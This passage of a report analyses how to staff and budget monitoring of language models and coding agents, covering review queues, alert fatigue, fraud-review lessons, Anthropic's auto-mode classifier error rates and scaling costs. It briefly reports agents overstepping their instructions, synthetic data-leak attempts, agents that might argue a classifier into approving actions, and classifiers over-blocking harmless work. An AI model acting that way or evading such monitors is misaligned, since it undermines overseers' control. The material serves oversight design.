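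A better ranking can recover some of the loss. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, studied this problem in security teams that monitor company networks. At one company, six rules in a single detection tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week. In their model, the researchers replaced the fixed threshold with a ranked list, which analysts worked down until their time ran out.

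Their software ranks an alert higher if the detection rule is severe, if the same machine has triggered many alerts or several different kinds, or if the alert is rare or doesn't recur on a regular schedule. Across eight datasets, the combined ranking had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. The method needs no training data and very little computing power. A similar ranking for a language model might put an account that triggers three kinds of flag in an hour above one that keeps triggering the same flag.

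Uetz and colleagues assume that every alert takes the same time to review. If a long agent session takes twenty minutes and a short chat takes two, an operator should also consider how much harm reviewers are likely to find per minute.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Reviewers need some idle time, because cases don't arrive evenly. Take one reviewer, with cases arriving at random and review times that vary around an average of s (queueing theorists call this the M/M/1 model). If the reviewer is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average wait before a review starts is

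$$W = \frac{u}{1-u}\,s$$

With five-minute reviews, raising a reviewer's utilisation from 60% to 90% increases the work done by half but makes the wait six times as long, from 7.5 minutes to 45.

A team that shares one queue does much better, because each case goes to whoever is free first. The 60 reviewers in the example would still be busy 99% of the time if cases arrived around the clock, which leaves almost no slack for an hour with more cases than usual. With 66 reviewers, about 19 would be on duty at any moment, and the average wait would be around two minutes. That calculation assumes cases arrive at a steady average rate, and a wave of attacks or a faulty monitor update would soon push the rate above that average.

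*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) presents an algorithm that considers how congested the review queue is when deciding which posts to send to people. It balances wrong classifications, harm from posts nobody reviews, and delay in the queue. A post worth sending to an idle team may not be worth sending when hundreds are already waiting. A system that ignores the queue can therefore make the wrong choice even if its harm estimates are accurate.

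Delays in review matter most when an agent is about to act. During a five-minute review, a fast agent could write another 300,000 tokens and run many commands. If the software has already let the agent delete a folder, the reviewer can investigate, restore a backup or suspend the account, but can't stop the deletion. To prevent an action, the software has to hold it until the reviewer decides, much as British banks may delay suspicious payments.

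Investigation after a harmful action is still useful because it can stop the next one and provide examples for training the monitor. OpenAI reviewed its coding agents in this way. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, faster monitoring could eventually allow checks before the agents act.

### What fraud teams learn from 100 checks a day

Fraud investigators have long had to choose a fixed number of cases from an enormous stream. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) models a team that can check 100 cards a day. Simple rules block obvious fraud before a payment, and a statistical model then ranks the payments that went through. Investigators telephone the cardholders at the top of the list and block any card that a criminal has used. This can prevent further fraud on the card, although it can't reverse the approval of the first payment.

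Investigators' answers also train the model. These answers are recent, but they cover only payments the model flagged as suspicious. Labels for the other payments arrive later, when customers complain or enough time passes without a complaint. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on each kind of label and averaged the two models' predictions, so that millions of older labels wouldn't outweigh the few answers from investigators.

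They tested this on more than 75 million real online payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. In the 2014–15 data, investigators found an average of 25 fraudulent cards per 100 checks using one model trained on both kinds of label mixed together, and 37, nearly 50% more, using the two separate models.

The researchers also trained an ideal model that had the correct label for every recent payment, information no real bank could have. It had a higher AUC than the combined model, 0.96 against 0.94, but found only 30 fraudulent cards per 100 checks. AUC measures how well a model ranks all payments, but investigators check only the highest-ranked ones. An operator with limited reviewers should compare monitors by how many harmful cases appear among those the team can check. The same caution applies to the AUC results of Uetz and colleagues.

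More investigators found more fraud, with diminishing returns. On a separate dataset from 2013, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues divided the number of fraudulent cards found by the most that the team could have found with its daily number of checks. This score rose from 0.40 with 100 checks a day to 0.48 with 300. On a day with 150 fraudulent cards, the smaller team would find 40 of a possible 100, and a team three times the size would find 72 of a possible 150, which is less than twice as many.

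### Who should review which case

Reviewers have different strengths, so an operator could assign each case to the person most likely to judge it correctly. The difficulty is that the best reviewer can't take every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, first train a model to predict $\hat p_{ij}$, the probability that reviewer j will decide case i correctly. Their software then chooses the assignments that maximise

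$$\sum_i \sum_j \hat p_{ij} A_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if reviewer j gets case i and 0 otherwise. Each case goes to exactly one reviewer or to an automatic classifier, and nobody gets more than their limit.

Assigning cases together, rather than one at a time, helps reviewers make more correct decisions. Suppose Ana is 95% likely to be right on the first case and 90% on the second, Ben is 90% likely to be right on the first and 60% on the second, and each has time for one case. If each case in turn goes to the most accurate available reviewer, Ana gets the first and Ben gets the second, for an average of 1.55 correct decisions. Giving Ben the first and Ana the second raises the average to 1.80.

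The researchers tested the method on bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts and a classifier. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and beat a competing assignment method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

An earlier test by part of the same team was less favourable to learned assignment. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, simulated 50 analysts under 300 combinations of workload limits, absences and team membership. The score counted each missed fraud as heavily as about 19 wrongly refused applications:

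| Who decides (mixed team of analysts) | Cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 918 |
| Classifier and people, random assignment | 746 to 768 |
| Classifier and people, each case in turn to the best available analyst | 773 to 790 |
| Classifier and people, best assignment for the whole batch | 765 to 789 |

People reduced the cost however the software assigned the cases, but random assignment worked best. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to predict each analyst's mistakes well. Learned assignment beat random assignment for some teams whose behaviour was easier to predict.

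FiFAR also shows that reviewers' independence matters. When cases were assigned at random, teams of ordinary analysts had costs of 731 to 742, compared with 813 to 816 for teams heavily swayed by the classifier's score, although the groups had similar accuracy on average. A reviewer who mostly agrees with the monitor corrects fewer of its mistakes, so an operator might ask reviewers for a first judgement before showing them the monitor's score.

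Both studies used simulated analysts, so the results can't show how much real reviewers would add. Serious misuse of a language model would also give the software less to learn from. The 2024 method trained on about 2,900 decisions per analyst, and more than a tenth of the alerts in some scenarios were real fraud. A reviewer in the earlier example would make that many decisions in about 35 working days, but if one flag in 100 were correct, only 29 of those cases would involve real harm. Random assignment is probably a sensible default until an operator has much more data.

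### Alert fatigue

The staffing formula assumes that reviewers are as attentive to the last case of the day as to the first, but people often stop paying attention when most alerts are false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large security operation led to a real attack. At that rate, a team reviewing 5,000 alerts a day would see about one real attack every two days. The survey's definition of alert fatigue includes the share of alerts that nobody decides on, so it covers overload as well as loss of attention.

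Doctors have the same problem with warnings in patient-record software. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined nearly 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug warnings received by 112 clinicians. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of repeated reminders rose by five percentage points.

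The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, and responses to six new reminders didn't fade over the following months. This suggests that showing people fewer, less repetitive alerts may help more than reducing their total workload. The study compared clinicians without assigning them different numbers of alerts, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

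Dismissing an alert can be the right decision. Ancker and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, often for good reasons. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out that dismissal may become a habit and lead clinicians to overlook a true warning. Measuring how often this happens requires knowing which alerts were correct, and a test with planted dangers provides that information.

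### Claude Code's permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later article, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had also set up rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled.

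Auto mode replaces the prompts with a classifier. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without it. For other actions, a fast check gives a single yes or no, and a slower check reasons about anything the fast one flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic measured these error rates:

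| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check prevents most false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer one. It asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so people see very few cases.

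For the 2026 article, Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Attention can fade within hours, even though it didn't fade over months among Ancker's clinicians.

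### What a person adds

People have information that a classifier doesn't. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one kind of case, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user would have known what they meant. A person can also take responsibility for a decision, and reviewers' judgements can improve the monitor, as they did for Dal Pozzolo's fraud model.

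These advantages are worth little if people approve requests without reading them. In the test, the classifier caught 937 dangerous commands and the humans caught 143, but the classifier had missed only six of those 143. Requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the total to 943 but interrupted users throughout every session.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product and had an interest in the result. However, its data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and may base that choice on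 the task.

A more important objection is that clicking through permission requests is very different from careful review. Someone with five minutes, the full record and a reason to expect trouble might catch much more than 13.6%. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they think when a request contains a real choice, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

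The evidence supports letting classifiers handle routine approvals and saving people's time for actions that are ambiguous or impossible to undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. When operators ask for a person's judgement, they should explain what could go wrong and give the reviewer enough time to check.

### Checking what nobody flagged

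Reviewers who see only flagged cases can measure false alarms but not misses. To measure misses, the operator can use random audits, in which people also review a sample of exchanges that the monitor passed.

Suppose the team in the example uses 5% of its capacity to audit 250 random unflagged exchanges a day. If n random checks find no harm, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 30 days and 7,500 clean checks, the operator can conclude at that confidence level that fewer than about 0.04% of unflagged exchanges are harmful. With 10 million exchanges a day, that could still mean up to 4,000 missed cases a day, so audits don't replace tests with known attacks.

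The operator can get more from the same 250 checks by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 50,000 exchanges a day score just below the threshold, and reviewers check 200 of them at random. Each checked exchange represents 250 in that group, so if two of the 200 are harmful, the monitor missed an estimated 500. If reviewers also confirm 500 harmful cases among the day's flags, recall is probably no better than about 50%. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true number missed could be from about 60 to 1,800, so the operator should combine several weeks of audits. The other 50 checks should go to the rest of the traffic, in case the monitor gives low scores to an entire kind of harm.

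Audits compete with urgent work for reviewers' time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that fraud investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because each check would take time away from riskier payments. An operator may therefore have to reserve time for audits and assign the audits to staff whose targets don't depend on finding harm.

Statistical correction is a poor substitute for the missing sample. Investigators saw only suspicious payments, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of payment that rarely reached them. With the correction, the model trained on investigators' answers found an average of 26 fraudulent cards per 100 checks, down from 32.

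Reports from users and staff can reveal some problems the monitor missed without taking up reviewers' time. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but it covers only problems that an employee noticed.

Random cases can also help an operator assess the reviewers. Alves and colleagues point out that an assignment system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, making that analyst's error rate look worse than everyone else's. They suggest regularly giving each analyst some random cases, so managers can compare analysts fairly and keep the assignment model up to date. Random cases will rarely include serious harm, so the operator should also plant some known harmful ones, as Anthropic did with its testers. The operator should then measure how many of these each reviewer catches late in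 a shift.

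## How much monitoring to add when generation speeds up

When a generator becomes four times as fast, it seems natural to buy four times as much monitoring. For a speed-up of k times, the reasoning is:

1. The generator writes k times as fast.
2. The service therefore produces k times as much text.
3. Each token costs as much to monitor as before.
4. The monitors send the same share of cases to people.
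5. The service therefore needs k times as many monitors and k times as many reviewers.

The conclusion follows if every step holds. The weakest step is the one from speed to volume.

### The same replies sooner, or more replies

Suppose a service writes 1,000 replies an hour, each 1,024 tokens long, at 250 tokens per second. Its monitor takes 36 ms to check a block of 256 tokens and flags 1% of replies, and a person spends five minutes on each flag. The generator then becomes four times as fast. The table compares two possible results.

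| | Before | Same replies, four times sooner | Four times as many replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write a block | 1,024 ms | 256 ms | 256 ms |
| Monitor's work per hour | 144 seconds | 144 seconds | 576 seconds |
| Flags per hour | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Reviewers' work per hour | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 200 minutes |

If users ask for the same replies, the total work stays the same and only the deadline gets tighter. This monitor still meets it easily, with a decision ratio of 0.14. A slower monitor might miss it, and adding more copies wouldn't help. Only the last column supports the proportional argument.

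The overall speed-up is often smaller than the increase in writing speed. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Codex took an estimated 3.1 seconds to start writing at each step, then wrote at about 61 tokens per second. A typical step of 184 tokens therefore took about 6.1 seconds. Writing four times as fast would cut that to about 3.9 seconds, so k would be 1.6.

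### Do people use a faster model more?

For chat, the best evidence suggests that they do, but only slightly. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Long answers and hard questions take more time, so simply comparing fast and slow answers would be misleading. The paper therefore also used days when a model's provider was congested and its answers took longer than usual for their length.

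Doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. If halving the wait raises that chance by the same amount, answers that arrive four times sooner would bring it to just under 26%. Including the study's estimate for later turns, users would ask roughly 8% more questions per conversation, which is much less than a fourfold increase.

Even 8% is probably too high for a service that is already quick. Most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations, and the chance of a second question barely changed between typical waits of 10 and 40 seconds. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer to begin. The delay didn't change how much people prompted, though they had assigned tasks to finish and so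 were less free to stop.

These studies can't show whether speed creates new uses, such as a program that calls a model after every keystroke. Price may matter more than speed in creating such uses. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates of the price elasticity of demand for cloud computing, meaning the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. The estimates run from about 0.5 to 1.2. If those values held when the price fell to a quarter of its original level, use would rise to between 2 and 5.3 times its original level.

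The evidence for language models is weaker. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that overall demand responded little to price, though it found some evidence that people used very cheap, fast models for far more tasks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents' average tokens per request rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while prices fell relative to quality. It couldn't establish that the lower prices caused the rise.

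An operator of a chat service can therefore plan for a small increase and adjust once real traffic arrives, but a new automated use needs its own forecast.

### How much more agents do

An agent alternates between writing and waiting for tools, such as a test run or a web search, and a faster generator shortens only the writing. Amdahl's law, a standard result about speeding up part of a task, gives the effect on the whole cycle:

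$$S = \frac{1}{(1-F) + F/k}$$

Here F is the share of the cycle spent writing, and S is the factor by which the agent's actions per hour increase. If F is 30%, a fourfold speed-up in writing gives an S of 1/(0.7 + 0.075), or 1.29. If F is 80%, S is 2.5. Even if writing took no time, S would not exceed 1.43 in the first case or 5 in the second.

Each further speed-up also multiplies an agent's actions per hour by a smaller factor. An agent that spent 80% of its time writing spends half its time writing after the first fourfold speed-up, so a second one multiplies its actions per hour by just 1.6.

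The measured share of time spent waiting for the model varies widely, mainly because agents do different work. Within a request, the developers Zhu and colleagues studied waited for the model about 41% of the time and for tools most of the rest. Over whole sessions, the model's share was only 3.3%, because the agents spent 92.3% of the time waiting for the developer. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran agents on test tasks with no person to wait for, and the model took 71% to 98% of the time. Their models were also fairly slow, at around 30 tokens per second in some tests, which raises that share.

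Three other sources give values within the range. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that tools took 54% to 73% of the time, and *AgentCgroup* (2026) counted the time needed to start the agent's software as well. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) measured agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The table applies Amdahl's law to each.

| Measurement | Time spent on the model | Actions per hour if the model is four times as fast |
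|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, whole sessions | 3.3% | 1.03× |
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | 27% to 46% | 1.25× to 1.53× |
| *AgentCgroup* | 40% to 45% | 1.43× to 1.51× |
| Zhu and colleagues, within a request | 41% | 1.44× |
| Yuan and colleagues | 71% to 98% | 2.1× to 3.8× |
| *OSWorld-Human* | 76% to 96% | 2.3× to 3.6× |

These gains are slightly too high for a generator that only writes faster, because some of the model's time goes to reading. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, writing took 91% to 98.6% of the model's time.

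The averages also don't show that most requests would finish much sooner, while a few long ones would hardly change. In TraceLab, the median request needed 28.8 seconds of the model's time and only 0.3 seconds of tool time. Tool calls longer than a minute were about 4% of calls but took 85% of the tool time. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) adds that faster replies can make more tool runs overlap, so a monitor may have to check more actions at once even if the daily total barely rises.

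Amdahl's law gives the number of actions for an agent that always has work to do. If a developer gives it the same ten tasks a day, it finishes earlier but takes no extra actions. An operator might instead use the speed to run teams of agents. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams gained less speed than Amdahl's law allows, even on tasks that split easily. Monitors must still check everything each agent writes, so monitoring can grow faster than the amount of finished work.

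### When the cost per token changes

The cost of monitoring a token varies. In chat, checking longer blocks lowers the cost per token. With agents, a monitor may need the session history to judge each action, so its cost depends more on the number of steps than on the number of tokens. In a typical TraceLab step, the model read about 119,000 tokens of stored history and then wrote 214 tokens. If an agent wrote the same text in twice as many steps, a monitor that read the history at each step would cost almost twice as much.

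A faster model could well take more steps, which would increase the computation needed for monitoring if the monitor runs at every step. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the smallest of three Qwen models generated text fastest and used its extra speed to take more, shorter steps. Storing the monitor's intermediate results would limit the added computation.

The share of exchanges that people review depends on what the new traffic contains. Suppose a service has 10 million exchanges a day and sends 5,000 to reviewers. It then adds 30 million routine code completions a day, of which monitors flag 0.01%, or 3,000, for review. Traffic has quadrupled, but the service needs only 1.6 times as many reviewers. If the new traffic came from people automating attacks, the service could need more than four times as many.

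### A fixed percentage of computing

An operator could avoid forecasting all this by always using, say, 10% of the generator's computing for monitoring. This rule requires no estimate of harm, is easy to audit, and makes it harder for managers to quietly cut monitoring when money is short.

Under the ten percent rule, the monitoring budget follows the computing cost of generation, but the risk may not. If a new chip cuts the cost of each reply to a quarter and the number of replies stays the same, the monitoring budget also falls to a quarter, although the replies are as dangerous as before. If the number of replies also quadruples, the total budget doesn't change, but each reply gets a quarter as much monitoring money as before. Ten percent also buys a much larger monitor for DiffusionGemma than for Gemma 4, and the rule leaves out reviewers' wages.

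### Spending until it stops paying

The alternative is to keep spending until another pound prevents no more than a pound of expected harm. Let B be the daily monitoring budget, including reviewers' time and the cost of delays and false alarms. The expected harm that remains is

$$H(B) = N\,b\,L\,\big(1 - R(B)\big)$$

where N is the number of exchanges a day, b the base rate of harmful ones, L the average loss from each, and R(B) the recall that the budget buys. The total B + H(B) is lowest when

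$$N\,b\,L\,R'(B) = 1$$

R′(B) is the extra recall from one more pound, so the left side is the harm that pound prevents. While that harm is above 1, the operator should spend more.

Suppose that a service would suffer £16,000 of harm a day without monitoring, and that every £1,000 spent halves whatever harm remains:

| Daily budget | Harm that remains | Harm prevented by the last £1,000 | Budget plus harm |
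|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £16,000 | | £16,000 |
| £1,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 | £9,000 |
| £2,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 | £6,000 |
| £3,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 | £5,000 |
| £4,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £5,000 |
| £5,000 | £500 | £500 | £5,500 |

The fourth £1,000 of monitoring only just pays for itself, so the operator stops at £4,000. How much should the operator spend when the generator becomes four times as fast?

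- **The same replies arrive sooner and the monitor still keeps up.** The budget stays at £4,000.
- **The same replies arrive sooner and some verdicts come too late.** Monitoring had prevented £15,000 of harm a day. If a tenth of that now gets through, a faster monitor is worth up to £1,500 more a day.
- **There are four times as many replies, with the same share of harmful ones.** Harm without monitoring rises to £64,000, and each halving costs £4,000. The budget rises to £16,000, exactly as the proportional argument predicts.
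- **There are four times as many replies, and all the extra ones are harmless.** Harm without monitoring stays at £16,000, but each halving now costs £4,000 because there is more to check. The budget rises to £8,000.

The 10% rule can do much worse. If generation cost £40,000 a day, the rule would also have set the monitoring budget at £4,000. If the cost of generating the same replies then fell to £10,000, the budget would fall to £1,000. This would save £3,000 a day on monitoring but add £7,000 of harm.

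### Harms nobody can price

Like the formula for stopping payments, this calculation needs a figure for the loss, and severe harms don't have one. For rare harms, the probability is just as uncertain. Suppose everyone agreed that a catastrophe would cost £100 billion. The expected harm is £100,000 a year if a service has a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to one, and £100 million a year if the chance is one in a thousand. An operator with no record of such events can't easily choose between those estimates, and the sensible monitoring budgets could differ greatly.

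Switching to a fixed percentage doesn't solve this, because choosing the percentage also requires a guess about harm. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks disputed judgements about blocking models are hard to avoid given the current science of risk assessment.

A reasonable compromise is to use the marginal calculation for harms with a known price, such as mistaken refunds, and to set a minimum standard for severe harms. The standard might be that skilled attackers fail to get detailed weapons instructions within a set number of hours. The operator then pays whatever it costs to meet the standard, or doesn't offer the model. Choosing the standard still takes judgement, but people can test whether a monitor meets it.

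### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

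The release pause is separate from the six-week delay in Johnson's headline. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay applies to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic is delaying it mainly to secure the model's weights and improve the model's alignment.

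Amodei based the release pause on the models' capability, not their speed. The same reasoning could apply to a fast generator whose monitors fail a safety test, because a company can launch a model later but can't take back weapons instructions that someone has already copied. However, a pause makes customers wait for a useful model, and people who want to misuse one may turn to a rival's. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a pause prevents more harm if competitors hold their models to a similar standard.

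### Choosing what to change

When traffic grows, operators can add monitors so that every case gets the same check as before. This doesn't help with tighter deadlines, and false alarms grow with the traffic, so there may be too few reviewers to check them. If an agent spends 30% of its time writing, an operator who buys four times as many monitors when text generation becomes four times faster will probably leave most of the new ones idle.

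Holding only irreversible actions limits the delay to where it prevents the most harm. Cosmic, a software company, reports an Anthropic finding that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a slow monitor needs two seconds per check, holding the irreversible ones adds 16 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for holding everything. People still couldn't review all the irreversible actions on a large service. With 10 million actions a day, 0.8% is 80,000, which would take about 950 reviewers at five minutes per action.

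The software also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. In TraceLab, three tools accounted for more than 80% of each agent's calls, and the most common one ran commands of any kind, so the software has to examine the command itself, not just the tool's name. Even the command may not be enough, because someone can undo a deletion only if a backup exists. Holding actions also doesn't protect people from replies that are dangerous to read.

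Checking high-risk uses more closely can add little to the monitoring budget. If 1% of traffic gets a check that costs ten times as much as the standard one, the total cost rises by 9%. Some high-risk uses may account for an even smaller share of traffic. Anthropic expected its restrictions on Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

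Monitoring can disrupt legitimate use much more than such figures suggest. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says it deliberately sets its safety classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic reduced the disruption by passing blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Attackers can also disguise a dangerous request as a routine one, so the rest of the traffic still needs a basic check.

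Slowing the generator gives every monitor more time without new hardware. For human readers, slowing the display is enough. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens per second and the service shows 100 per second. The model writes a 256-token block in 256 ms, much faster than the reasoning monitor can check it (664 ms), but the block takes 2.56 seconds to display. The first words appear after 0.92 seconds, and the monitor finishes checking each later block before it is due to appear.

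An operator who holds text for checking has a reason to release it gradually afterwards, because readers might prefer to watch it appear. When compar:IA showed a stored answer all at once, the answer won 29% of the votes that picked a winner. The same text won 57% when visitors had watched it appear. Part of the difference may come from the answer beside it, which was often still being written. Chen and colleagues found a smaller penalty, measured by thumbs-up ratings, when both answers appeared at once. Gradual release does make readers wait if they want to skip to the end of a long answer.

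An agent's software gains nothing from a gradual display, and slowing the generator gives up the speed the operator paid for. If an agent spends eight seconds writing and two seconds using a tool for each action, a generator four times as fast cuts the cycle from ten seconds to four. Slowing it to its old speed would lose the whole gain, but holding every action for a 664 ms check would still leave the agent 2.1 times as fast as it was with the old generator.
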